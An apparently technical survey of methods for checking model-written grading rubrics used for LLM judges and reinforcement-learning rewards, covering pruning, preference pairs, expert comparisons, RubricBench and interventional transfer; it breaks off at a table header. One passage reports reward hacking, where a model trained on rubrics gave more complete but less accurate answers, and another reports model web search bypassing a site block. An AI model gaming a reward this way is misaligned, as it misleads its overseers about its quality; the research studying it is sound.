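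The first draft of the rubric ranked Claude's response above Gemini's, as the physicians did. The gap-filling step then added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's response failed this criterion because it told the user plainly that this was anaphylaxis, while Gemini's passed because it said "could be", which put Gemini's response ahead. The criterion had a negative edge, so pruning removed it, and Claude's response led again. Over all eight test responses, the correlation with the physicians' rubric fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after gap-filling and rose to 0.925 after pruning, although a correlation based on eight responses can vary widely by chance.

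The same pruning step removed criteria against reassuring the user that the friend can stay at home and against giving advice that could increase the danger. Tkachenko and colleagues defend the deletions, arguing that some of these criteria did not distinguish between any of the example responses and that a rubric can't list every possible mistake. Deleting such criteria is reasonable for comparing today's leading models but riskier in training, where a model may develop a fault that none of the examples had.

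### Eight responses give a noisy estimate

Five strong and three weak responses are very few. If a criterion's true pass rates are 0.6 for the strong model and 0.4 for the weak one, the standard error of the measured edge is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{3}} \approx 0.36$$

This is more than three times the pruning threshold. A different verdict on one weak response moves the edge by 0.33, which is enough to delete a criterion. The next table gives the chance of deletion for several pairs of true pass rates, assuming the judge gives the same verdict in all three runs.

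| Strong model's pass rate | Weak model's pass rate | True edge | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 90% |

The test is fairly reliable for criteria that separate the two models sharply. But it deletes about a fifth of the moderately useful criteria and keeps about two-fifths of the moderately harmful ones. Pruning can still improve a rubric of about 30 criteria, because the remaining criteria often cover part of what a wrongly deleted one measured.

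Repeating the judge's verdicts does little to reduce this noise. In a separate test, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across repeated runs 97.2% of the time, so the second and third runs mostly reproduce the first. Rubricon uses 24 verdicts per criterion. Using them to judge twelve strong and twelve weak responses once each would lower the standard error from 0.36 to 0.20. This would require sixteen more responses per prompt, but every criterion for that prompt could share them.

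Researchers can also pool similar criteria from many prompts. One unrequested word limit on one prompt provides little evidence, but if the author model adds such limits to 500 prompts, the standard error of their average edge falls to about 0.016, assuming the prompts are independent. The average can't show whether any single limit is justified, but it can show that the model tends to add unhelpful limits, which new instructions might correct.

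### Circular evidence from the strong model

In Tkachenko and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1 is both the strong model and the model that writes the criteria. It writes them with its own responses in view and is credited when those responses pass more often than Llama's. A criterion that merely describes how GPT-5.1 tends to organise an answer would therefore have a high edge.

The expert rubrics provide an independent check on this, since the eight responses in the final comparison came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and not from GPT-5.1. The improvement therefore can't be only a preference for one model's habits. But leading models share many habits, such as writing long answers with headings and caveats, and a criterion that rewards these could still pass. An easy precaution is to take the strong responses from a different developer's models and withhold some of those responses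 from the model writing the criteria.

The large gap in ability between the two models causes another problem. A criterion that separates GPT-5.1's responses from those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, may be so easy to meet that it doesn't separate the responses of two leading models. A closer pair would give a more relevant test, but the stronger model would more often write the worse response.

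### Using preference pairs

Labelled preference pairs remove the need to assume that the stronger model's response is better. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues give a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and have it write criteria that explain the difference. The same model then uses the rubric to predict which of the two responses the label favours, and they discard the rubric if the prediction is wrong. When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, the model must predict at least half of the pairs correctly, and only the correctly predicted pairs enter the training data.

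This tests the rubric as a whole, so a bad criterion survives if the others outweigh it. A single pair is also weak evidence, because a useless rubric passes half the time by luck. Suppose half of the rubrics are useless and the rest lead to the right choice 90% of the time. The share of useless rubrics after filtering is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.36$$

The filter would remove only about half of the bad rubrics, and fewer if the model can often pick the better response without a rubric, because a useless rubric would then pass more than half the time. Kawabata and Sugawara correct for this by comparing judgements with and without the rubric.

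The author model has also seen the labels, so it can write a rubric that describes the preferred response and then passes a test on that same response. In an example from the paper, a user asks for the negative of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and one criterion requires the response to keep the original grammatical structure and key components. "Hearing from you did not delight me" is also negative and means the same, but it might fail that criterion. A second pair of responses that the author model hasn't seen would be a fairer test.

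Some labels come from models or programs instead of people. Liu and colleagues had two reward models (models trained to score responses) rank the answers in the medical and science data. In one instruction-following dataset, programs checked whether a response obeyed every constraint. Programs can be more reliable than people on narrow points like a word count, but a medical rubric that agrees with two reward models may repeat their mistakes.

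### Testing against expert grades

Experts can grade a small set of examples themselves. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard, for a model that rewrites questions as search queries. They don't use a rubric for training until it has passed an admission test:

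1. They sample 100 questions with rewrites. The sample includes rewrites that change the question and ones that copy it, and searches that find the answer and ones that miss it.
2. An expert grades each rewrite 0, 1 or 2, according to whether the passages it finds answer the question. The expert also gives four marks that explain the grade, for keeping the meaning, naming the right entities, being specific and being well formed.
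3. These explanations become a rubric with four weighted criteria.
4. A judge scores the rewrites with the rubric. The rubric must separate strong rewrites from weak ones and put them in the experts' order.

The main grade has an advantage over a general opinion about quality because it depends on whether the search worked. A rewrite that sounds professional but finds nothing useful gets a 0, so a criterion that rewards only how a query sounds should correlate poorly with the grades.

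However, Bansal and colleagues don't report how closely the rubric matched the experts or how close a match it needed. They describe the outcome grades as held out, but the same 100 examples supplied the explanations on which the rubric was based and the sample scores in the judge's prompt. A test on fresh examples would be more convincing. Even then, a correlation of 0.5 on 100 examples would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.63, so a test of this size is enough to reject a very bad rubric but not to reliably rank two decent ones.

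One hundred examples are enough only because every query rewrite shares the same four criteria. If each prompt has its own rubric, experts need to grade responses to each prompt, which soon takes nearly as much work as writing the rubrics by hand.

### Testing against deliberately bad answers

Researchers can create bad responses instead of looking for them. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) paired physician-written answers from HealthBench with answers written by a Qwen model. They gave the model the patient's question but told it to follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. A rubric succeeds if it gives the physician's answer the higher score.

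Dhole and Agichtein first tried this on HealthBench's own criteria. Criteria written for the particular question identified the physician's answer more accurately than 37 criteria shared among groups of questions, which in turn did better than no rubric. The broadest criteria, which covered five general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, often produced ties because both answers met them. Model-written rubrics did better when the model was shown rubrics for similar questions than when it was shown random examples or none.

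But the answers labelled good are far from perfect. In Dhole and Agichtein's test, the physicians' answers earned only about 37% of the available points under the physicians' own rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers scored poorly, and treated them as ordinary examples instead of models to imitate. The answers labelled bad may also be better than their label suggests, because a capable model trying to satisfy irrelevant criteria can still answer the patient's question, perhaps at greater length than a busy physician would. When a rubric gives the supposedly bad answer a higher score, someone has to read both answers before concluding that the rubric is wrong.

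The four kinds of evidence need very different amounts of human labelling:

| Evidence of quality | Human labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker models | None | Rewards the strong model's habits |
| Preference pairs | At least one comparison per prompt, unless a model or program supplies it | One pair says little about any single criterion |
| Expert-graded examples | About 100 examples with five marks each, for one shared rubric | Too much work for a separate rubric per prompt |
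| Expert answers and deliberately bad ones | One expert-written answer per prompt | The labels "good" and "bad" may be wrong |

Running Rubricon's version of the test on Goel and colleagues' 68,720 training criteria would require about 1.6 million judge verdicts and no human labels. A sensible compromise is to run it on all the criteria, then have experts grade responses for a random sample of prompts to estimate how often the stronger model's response was actually better.

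### When the judge is at fault

All these tests depend on a judge, so a surprising result may come from the judge's verdicts rather than the criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts, using expert-written criteria. Agreement between the judge and the experts had a kappa of 0.58, so the judge was much better than chance but often wrong. On a subset of 367 verdicts, it agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for non-experts. The judge is far more consistent than accurate, so running it again mostly reproduces its errors.

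Suppose the judge wrongly fails a share $a$ of the responses that meet a criterion and wrongly passes a share $b$ of those that don't. If these rates are the same for both models' responses, then

$$\text{measured edge} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true edge}$$

If both error rates are set to 27.5% to match the 72.5% agreement, a true edge of 0.20 shrinks to 0.09. Such errors make useful criteria harder to tell from useless ones, but on average they don't reverse the direction of the edge.

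Judging errors that favour one model are worse. Suppose half of each model's responses meet a criterion, so its edge should be zero. If the judge wrongly passes 30% of the strong model's failing responses because they are fluent, but only 10% of the weak model's, the measured pass rates are 65% and 55%. The criterion then appears to have an edge of 0.10, all of it due to the judge's errors.

The second rubric that Tkachenko and colleagues print contains errors of this sort. A user in a Nigerian village asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. One criterion applies only "if the response mentions essential medicine status". GPT-5.2's response didn't mention that status, but the judge failed the response on this criterion anyway. Another criterion forbids promoting a brand as superior. The response only gave Xylocaine as another name for the drug, but the judge failed it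 in one of three runs.

Pruning removed both criteria, along with one that rewarded a standard disclaimer. Together the three had given 4.3 weighted points to a response that physicians considered worse. Removing them improved the scores, even though the first two were correct and the judge had misapplied them. Rewording the first as "does not deny that lidocaine is an essential medicine" would keep its content and avoid the condition that the judge mishandled. A person can check whether a suspicious criterion is wrong or misapplied by grading the eight responses on it. If the edge is still negative with human verdicts, the criterion or the assumption about which model is better needs attention. If it becomes positive, the wording or the judge does.

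### Faults that leave no trace in the responses

Measuring how existing criteria behave can't show that a criterion is missing. Rubricon partly addresses this by probing the rubric with a bad response, which gives an example of how the rubric can be hacked. For the lidocaine question, this step added a criterion that people without training shouldn't buy and inject the drug, even if a pharmacy will sell it to them. The probe relies on a model to find the defects, so it will miss a medical error that the reviewing model would also make.

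The test also misses a bad criterion when the strong and weak models make the same mistake. For example, the model-written rubric for the savings question rewarded calculating a figure, even though the question gave no interest rate. If the strong model asks for the rate and the weak one invents it, the criterion gets a negative edge and the test catches it. If both models invent a rate, both pass and the edge is zero, so the test misses the fault. Adding more responses from the same two models wouldn't help.

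A criterion that every response fails also has an edge of zero. It may be a demanding requirement that a future model will meet, and so worth keeping, or an impossible one, like converting all cases of SQL. The pass rate is the same either way, so someone who knows the subject has to decide. Tkachenko and colleagues included responses from models newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, but they say it is unclear how long the rubrics will keep distinguishing better responses as models improve. They recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics. Repeating the test when a stronger model appears requires no new human labels, and it may show that a criterion that once looked impossible can be met.

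## Comparing model-written rubrics with expert-written ones

Comparing a model-written rubric with one that an expert wrote for the same prompt can reveal missing criteria, because the expert may have included a requirement that the model omitted. Testing the existing criteria on good and bad responses won't reveal these omissions, since a missing criterion has no pass rate. The comparison requires expert-written rubrics for at least some of the prompts, and it relies on their being correct, which they sometimes aren't.

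### Matching criteria and correlating scores

Semantic matching and score correlation can compare a model with an expert just as they compare two author models. Suppose a pharmacist writes five criteria for the warfarin question, and a researcher looks for the closest counterpart to each in the model-written rubric:

| Pharmacist's criterion | Closest model-written criterion | Match |
|---|---|---|
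| Says that the combination can cause bleeding | States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | Yes |
| Does not advise stopping warfarin | Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | Yes |
| Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller | Names a safer painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | Borderline |
| Lists the signs of internal bleeding | None | No |
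| Asks about past stomach ulcers | None | No |

The model's 150-word limit has no counterpart either. Recall is the share of the expert's criteria that the model's rubric also contains, and precision is the share of the model's criteria that the expert's rubric also contains. If the borderline pair doesn't count, recall is 2 out of 5, precision is 2 out of 4, and F1 is 0.44. If it counts, recall is 3 out of 5, precision is 3 out of 4, and F1 is 0.67.

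Score correlation ignores the wording. Here are one judge's scores for four replies to the patient, with all criteria weighted equally:

| Reply | Pharmacist's rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The rubrics disagree only about whether A or B is best. Spearman's rank correlation, where $d_i$ is the difference between a reply's two ranks and $n$ is the number of replies, is

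$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The correlation between the two rubrics' scores doesn't reflect how high the scores are, so it would stay the same if the model-written rubric gave every reply an extra 0.2. The judge's habits also affect it, because a judge that passes long replies too easily will move those replies up in both rankings. Semantic matching needs no verdicts on responses, but a person or model has to decide which criteria match and can get that wrong.

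### When the two measures disagree

Dhole and Agichtein used both measures on 300 questions from HealthBench. Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics, and a smaller Qwen model rated the similarity of each model-written criterion to each physician-written one from 0 to 9. Each criterion's score was its rating against the most similar criterion in the other rubric, so the F1 here is an average degree of similarity from 0 to 1, not the share of criteria that matched. For the correlation, a judge used both rubrics to score one physician's answer to each question.

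They repeated the matching on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions with about 2,500 criteria, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | Matching F1, HealthBench | Matching F1, ResearchRubrics | Score correlation, HealthBench | Average score of physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
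| With rubrics for random questions as examples | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| With rubrics for similar questions as examples | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| After training with GRPO | 0.551 | not tested | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| After training to reproduce physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | not tested | 0.457 | 0.287 |

Under the physicians' own rubrics, the average score was 0.366.

GRPO training improved the matching but lowered the correlation below that of the untrained model. Its reward gave the most weight to similarity to the physicians' criteria, so the model learned to do well on something close to the matching measure. Training the model to reproduce physicians' rubrics worsened the matching and slightly improved the correlation.

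Examples from similar questions gave the best result on both measures. But Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement in GPT-5.1's rubrics when they gave it expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset. They suggest their long instructions already contained most of what the model could learn from the examples.

One rubric in Dhole and Agichtein's paper shows that model-written criteria can match expert-written ones and still produce the wrong scores. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Given only the question, the model wrote ten criteria. Five award a total of 17 points for good behaviour, such as recommending an immediate transfer. The other five deduct a total of 17 points, but they also describe good behaviour. For example, a reply loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications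 without professional care".

A reply that met all ten criteria would therefore score 0. A reply that recommended the transfer and then gave all the dangerous advice the rubric was meant to forbid could get full marks. The similarity ratings can't detect this, because the rater sees the text of the criteria without the points. Dhole and Agichtein criticise the rubric for being generic, but the reversed points are a worse fault. They may also help explain why the physicians' answers averaged below zero on rubrics of this kind.

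The correlations in the table are calculated across different questions, with one answer to each. Some of the agreement may come from short answers that score badly under any rubric. For a rubric that will serve as a reward, the correlation across answers to the same prompt matters more.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, also found a difference between the two measures. They had two models write rubrics in four setups and compared the results with the rubrics of PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. The "augmented" setups brought scores much closer to those from the PaperBench rubrics, and the best of them approached the human baseline, but semantic similarity improved only modestly.

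Hong and colleagues also found that the model-written rubrics were too fine-grained and tended to produce high scores. Both faults can distort a comparison. If an author model splits one expert criterion into four narrow ones, a strict matcher may reject all four, even though together they test the same thing. The high scores may not show up in a correlation, but they matter if a project uses a fixed pass mark.

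### The matching prompt can decide the result

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* shows how much F1 depends on the definition of a match. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5) wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations. For the same rubrics, F1 was about 0.5 with Dhole and Agichtein's similarity ratings, but as low as 0.1 when the prompt counted a match only if one criterion logically implied the other.

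The share of criteria reported as matching also depends on which similarity rating researchers choose as the cutoff. Among the Opus 5 criteria that a GPT-5.6 response already met, 41% had a physician-written counterpart rated 5 or higher out of 9 for similarity, 22% had one rated 7 or higher, and 3% had one rated 9.

An F1 of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Matching each model-written rubric with the physicians' rubric for an unrelated question would show how much similarity comes just from both rubrics being about medicine.

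Comparisons between author models are safer if they all use the same matching prompt. In this study, the three author models' F1 scores differed by no more than 0.04. The score correlations also depended on which models' responses the judge scored, although the ranking of the author models stayed fairly stable.

### The gap on RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing which rubric leads a judge to choose the response people preferred. Their benchmark, RubricBench, has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets. About 37% of the pairs are general chat, 24% coding, 24% science, 9% instruction following, and 7% safety.

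The pairs were chosen to be difficult. A pair qualified if the prompt had several stated or unstated requirements, if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when comparing the responses, or if the worse response looked better on the surface. Looking better could mean being at least 1.5 times as long, having neater formatting or sounding more confident.

Nine annotators wrote the expert rubrics. For each prompt, two of them independently drafted two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. The criteria included requirements that the prompt didn't state, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that the annotators agreed on and removing any that were ambiguous or inessential. The team checked the rubrics for contradictions and overlap, then tried some of the safety and reasoning rubrics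 on other model responses. Most finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

Each judge chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the experts' rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Experts' rubric | Own rubric | Gap between rubrics | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
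| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |

Writing its own rubric helped every judge at least a little, but the experts' rubrics helped far more. The gap between the two was smallest for Gemini-3-Pro, at 22 points.

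More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision changed Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 58.0% to 58.2% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by a percentage point. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each expert rubric.

Zhang and colleagues also matched the criteria from five methods of writing rubrics, counting two criteria as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses.

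| Method | Criteria per rubric | Expert criteria recovered | Model-written criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval recovered the most expert criteria, possibly because it starts from general criteria written by people.

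### How much of the gap comes from the author models

The rubrics cause most of the gap in accuracy. On the same 100 pairs, human judges scored 92% with the experts' rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, while Gemini scored 83% and 54% as the judge. Switching from the experts' rubrics to Gemini's lowered accuracy by about 30 points for both judges, but using Gemini instead of a person as the judge lowered it by only 7 to 9 points.

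Those 7 to 9 points still reflect real judging errors. In one coding example, the experts' rubric required a complete function that the user could paste in. The judge noted that only one response provided it, then chose the other for its better explanation.

The instructions to the author models may explain part of the gap. The OpenRubric prompt specifies a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request, whereas the human annotators had a safety category and knew to look for unstated requirements. That would help explain why the models' rubrics required compliance with requests that a good response should refuse, and with requests that a response can't fulfil, such as the one to convert every case of SQL. In one safety example, where a user asks for a lurid description of a real celebrity's headless body, the experts' rubric requires a refusal,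 while the model's rewards sensory detail.

On the safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash was right 25% of the time with its own OpenRubric checklist and 91% with the experts' rubric. These pairs make up 7% of the benchmark, so they account for about 4.6 points of the overall 27-point gap. Telling the model to consider whether to refuse the request might recover much of that. The gap was 28 points for chat and 29 for coding, but only 11 for instruction following, where the prompt states most of the requirements. This pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that models can list a user's stated requirements but often miss the unstated ones.

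The selection of pairs probably makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. DeepSeek's 38.8% without a rubric is well below chance, so the benchmark clearly contains many pairs that mislead judges. Both kinds of rubric would probably do better on randomly chosen pairs, but model-written ones would probably improve more, because a model misled by a response's polish may also write criteria that reward polish. The expert annotators drafted their rubrics without seeing the responses, so the polish couldn't mislead them.

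### An unmatched criterion may be a good one

Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched criteria the "hallucination rate", a term that is too harsh. In a separate part of the study, Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary the criteria were. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the experts' criteria in the lowest category, for invented or irrelevant requirements. These ratings come from a model and may be too generous, but they suggest that most unmatched criteria are related to the task.

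Long rubrics also have a high unmatched rate even when they include everything the experts wrote. OpenRubric's rubrics average 15.4 criteria. If the expert rubric has five, and each can match only one of OpenRubric's, at least 10.4 of the 15.4, or 68%, must be unmatched. The actual rate was 72.6%. OpenRubric's low recall is more worrying, because the length of its rubrics doesn't explain why they miss expert criteria.

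The unmatched rate is also higher because the senior reviewer removed criteria that only one annotator had proposed. A model that wrote one of these criteria would get no credit for it.

The matching is also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with the matching model on 79% of 200 sampled criteria, but if about 70% of those criteria had no match, a matcher that always answered "no match" would agree with the annotators about 70% of the time. The sample was stratified, so the share without a match may have been different, but a kappa would still have been more informative than raw agreement because it corrects for chance agreement.

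Even so, the unmatched criteria may lower accuracy. OpenRubric recovers 47.5% of the experts' criteria, or about 2.4 out of five. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with slightly fewer, two random expert criteria, but only 58% with its own full rubric. The eleven or so unmatched criteria may have led it to choose the wrong response, or the criteria that models recover may be the obvious ones, which both responses meet. Researchers could find out by deleting the unmatched criteria and running the judge again.

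### A newer result with an older author

The 59.8% that Tkachenko and colleagues reported on RubricBench in October 2026 isn't comparable with the judges' accuracies above, because it counts only comparisons where the two responses' scores differed by more than 0.10. That left 1,760 of 3,441 comparisons, or 51%. If the judge had guessed on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been

$$0.51 \times 59.8\% + 0.49 \times 50\% \approx 55\%$$

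GPT-5.1 scored 54.6% in the original study with rubrics it wrote in a single step. The judging method was different, and 55% could be slightly too low because small score differences may carry some information. Still, the pipeline of drafting, probing and pruning doesn't seem to have closed much of the gap.

GPT-5.1 also wrote the rubrics in the newer study, so the result doesn't show how well later models write them. The HealthBench comparison used a later model, Opus 5, and found only moderate agreement with physicians, but it didn't test preferences between responses. Citing the 27-point gap as a fact about current models would first require rerunning the benchmark.

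### Faults in the experts' rubrics

Treating the expert rubric as correct counts every difference as the model's mistake. However, RIFT's annotators found many faults in human-written rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues read many expert rubrics before choosing their benchmarks and rejected many datasets. They kept three subjects from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, but dropped chemistry because its criteria were vague or hedged and inconsistent about numerical precision. They also required at least ten expert criteria per task on three of their four expert-rubric benchmarks. Their correlations were therefore measured against a selected set of expert rubrics.

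The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour has problems too. It awards seven points for saying that walking and "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour, but deducts ten for recommending "light abdominal pressure" for the same problem, so a reply could gain and lose points for nearly the same advice. Four of the criteria, worth 37 of the 75 available points, reward getting her to a better-equipped facility or seeking outside help. That emphasis may be deliberate, since the transfer could save her life, but a model that wrote only one criterion for transfer or outside help would give it much less weight.

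Physicians' answers don't consistently score higher on physicians' rubrics either. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* repeated Dhole and Agichtein's test with deliberately bad answers, and the physician's answer scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. Some of the physicians' answers may be too brief. But if one physician's answer often fails another physician's criteria, a model-written rubric shouldn't have to match those criteria exactly to count as good.

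In finance, an expert rubric can go out of date. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinAutoRubric* that new company filings change which figures are correct, and that firms differ in what evidence they allow and what risks they consider important. In their system, GPT-5.6 looks up or calculates every expected value as of a stated date, and Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and repeats the calculations.

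A matching rule better suited to factual tasks counts an expert criterion as covered only if the generated rubric gives the same expected value. Without this requirement, two criteria about a company's debt ratio could match even if they specified different ratios. On three finance benchmarks, the system covered more of the experts' criteria than any rival method. Its scores were about as close to the experts' scores as the best rival's were, so better matching again didn't produce better score agreement.

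A poor match between a model-written rubric and the expert-written reference doesn't show which is better. A fairer procedure is to collect the criteria that appear in only one of the two rubrics, hide who wrote them, and ask another expert which ones belong in the rubric.

### How closely two experts would match

To interpret a recall of 54%, we need to know what share of one expert's criteria a second expert would recover. If a second expert would recover 55%, CheckEval is already about as good as that expert, but if the figure is 90%, CheckEval misses many criteria that experts consider obvious. Both recall figures have to be measured with the same matching prompt, since changing the prompt can move F1 from 0.5 to 0.1.

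Zhang and colleagues collected the right data for this baseline because two annotators independently drafted every rubric, but they report results only for the merged rubrics. Comparing the two drafts of each rubric would require no further annotation.

In the software study by Shi and colleagues, people's verdicts often changed when they used a colleague's rubric, which provides a rough baseline for scores. The study covered only five bugs, and its kappas aren't comparable with a rank correlation. But it suggests that a model-written rubric could quite often lead to different verdicts from an expert's and still be within the range of human disagreement. Hong and colleagues' finding that their best setup approached a human baseline suggests the same for paper reproduction.

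Each project should measure how much experts' rubrics differ in its own subject, because two experts may write nearly the same rubric for a tax calculation and very different ones for a short story. Where experts differ widely, averaging several of their rubrics or collecting preferences between responses may give a better standard than one expert's rubric.

### Vetting an author model with a small reference set

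Expert-written rubrics are expensive. HealthBench's 262 physicians wrote an average of 185 criteria each. Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* needed 17.7 minutes per rubric. At that rate, writing one rubric for each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take about 1,475 hours and cost about $148,000 at $100 an hour. This estimate is rough because the tasks differ and it leaves out recruitment and quality control.

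A project that wants to know whether an author model is good enough needs far fewer. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the ones it plans to use, with extra prompts from any subject where mistakes would be dangerous.
2. Have two experts independently write a rubric for each prompt. At the same rate, this takes about 59 hours.
3. Have the author model write rubrics for the same prompts without access to the experts' work.
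4. Match the model's criteria with each expert's, and the experts' with each other's.
5. Score several responses to each prompt with all three rubrics, using the same judge, and correlate the rankings within each prompt.
6. Have a third expert review the unmatched criteria without knowing who wrote them.

If the model agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with each other, and the third expert finds few serious omissions, that supports using the model to write rubrics for the project's other prompts. The project can also reuse the set to test later author models with little new human work.

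One hundred prompts are enough to reject a bad author model but often too few to choose between two decent ones. With 105 HealthBench conversations, the score correlation was 0.06 higher for Opus 5 than for Qwen3.8-27B, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.15. Distinguishing a difference of 0.06 from zero at that level of noise would take about twice as many conversations.

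A good result applies only to prompts like the ones in the reference set. On RubricBench, Gemini-3-Flash with its own checklists judged 74% of the instruction-following pairs correctly but only 25% of the safety pairs. A project that tested the model on instruction-following prompts and then used it for safety prompts would get rubrics that usually favoured the wrong response.

The result can also be too good if the author model has already seen the reference rubrics. HealthBench's rubrics are public, so a model may have learned them in training or may find them online. Lee and colleagues blocked their models from two websites that host benchmark data, but the models' web search ran on the provider's servers and bypassed the block, so they also checked the logs automatically for signs of copying. These precautions can't remove what a model learned in training. Using a private reference set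 avoids this problem, as long as nobody repeatedly adjusts the author model's instructions to improve its score on that set. If someone does, the final test needs new prompts.

Two rubrics that agree on current responses may disagree after training, because training changes the responses. The model-written rubric and the pharmacist's may rank current replies to the warfarin question in the same order because the replies that list the signs of internal bleeding also name a safer painkiller. But only the pharmacist's rubric requires the signs of bleeding, so a model trained on the model-written rubric could learn to name the painkiller and leave out the signs. The correlation on current replies can't reveal this risk, because none of those replies does one without the other.

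## Editing responses to see whether a rubric tracks quality

Researchers can create the missing kind of reply by editing an ordinary one. Suppose a reply to the warfarin question names no safer painkiller and lists no signs of internal bleeding, and adding a sentence about a painkiller raises its score on the model-written rubric. If its score on the pharmacist's rubric stays the same, a model could earn the extra reward in training without improving by the pharmacist's standard.

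Checking that rubric scores correlate with quality on ordinary replies isn't enough, because training can separate qualities that usually occur together. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using RubricHub's rubrics and a strong judge. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight went to including something and under 9% to being correct or leaving something out.

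### Interventional transfer

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues use such edits to measure whether two rubrics track the same qualities. A model edits a response to pass every criterion in one rubric, or to fail every one, and changes as little else as possible. A judge then applies the other rubric to the original and the edited response. If the two rubrics track the same qualities, many of the judge's verdicts should differ between the two responses.

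Suppose the second rubric has $n$ criteria, of which the original response passes $P_0$ and the edited one $P_1$. The transfer from an edit to pass the first rubric is $Q^+$, and from an edit to fail it $Q^-$:

$$Q^{+} = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{n - P_0} \qquad\qquad Q^{-} = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0}$$

Each denominator counts only the criteria that could move in the intended direction.

Suppose a reply passes six of the ten criteria in the pharmacist's rubric. It fails two of the four model-written criteria because it names no painkiller and runs to 200 words. A model then edits the reply to pass all four. Naming a painkiller satisfies two more of the pharmacist's criteria, but cutting the reply to 150 words removes advice that another of them requires. The edited reply passes seven of the ten, so $Q^+ = (7-6)/4 = 0.25$. A second edit makes the original reply fail all four model-written criteria. That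 version passes only two of the pharmacist's criteria, so $Q^- = (6-2)/6 = 0.67$.

Skalnes and colleagues applied this method to the 105 HealthBench conversations, fifteen from each of seven themes, for which Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus 5 had written rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the responses, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them. The researchers weighted all criteria equally and added them up across conversations before dividing.

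| The edit makes the response | Criteria measured | Result |
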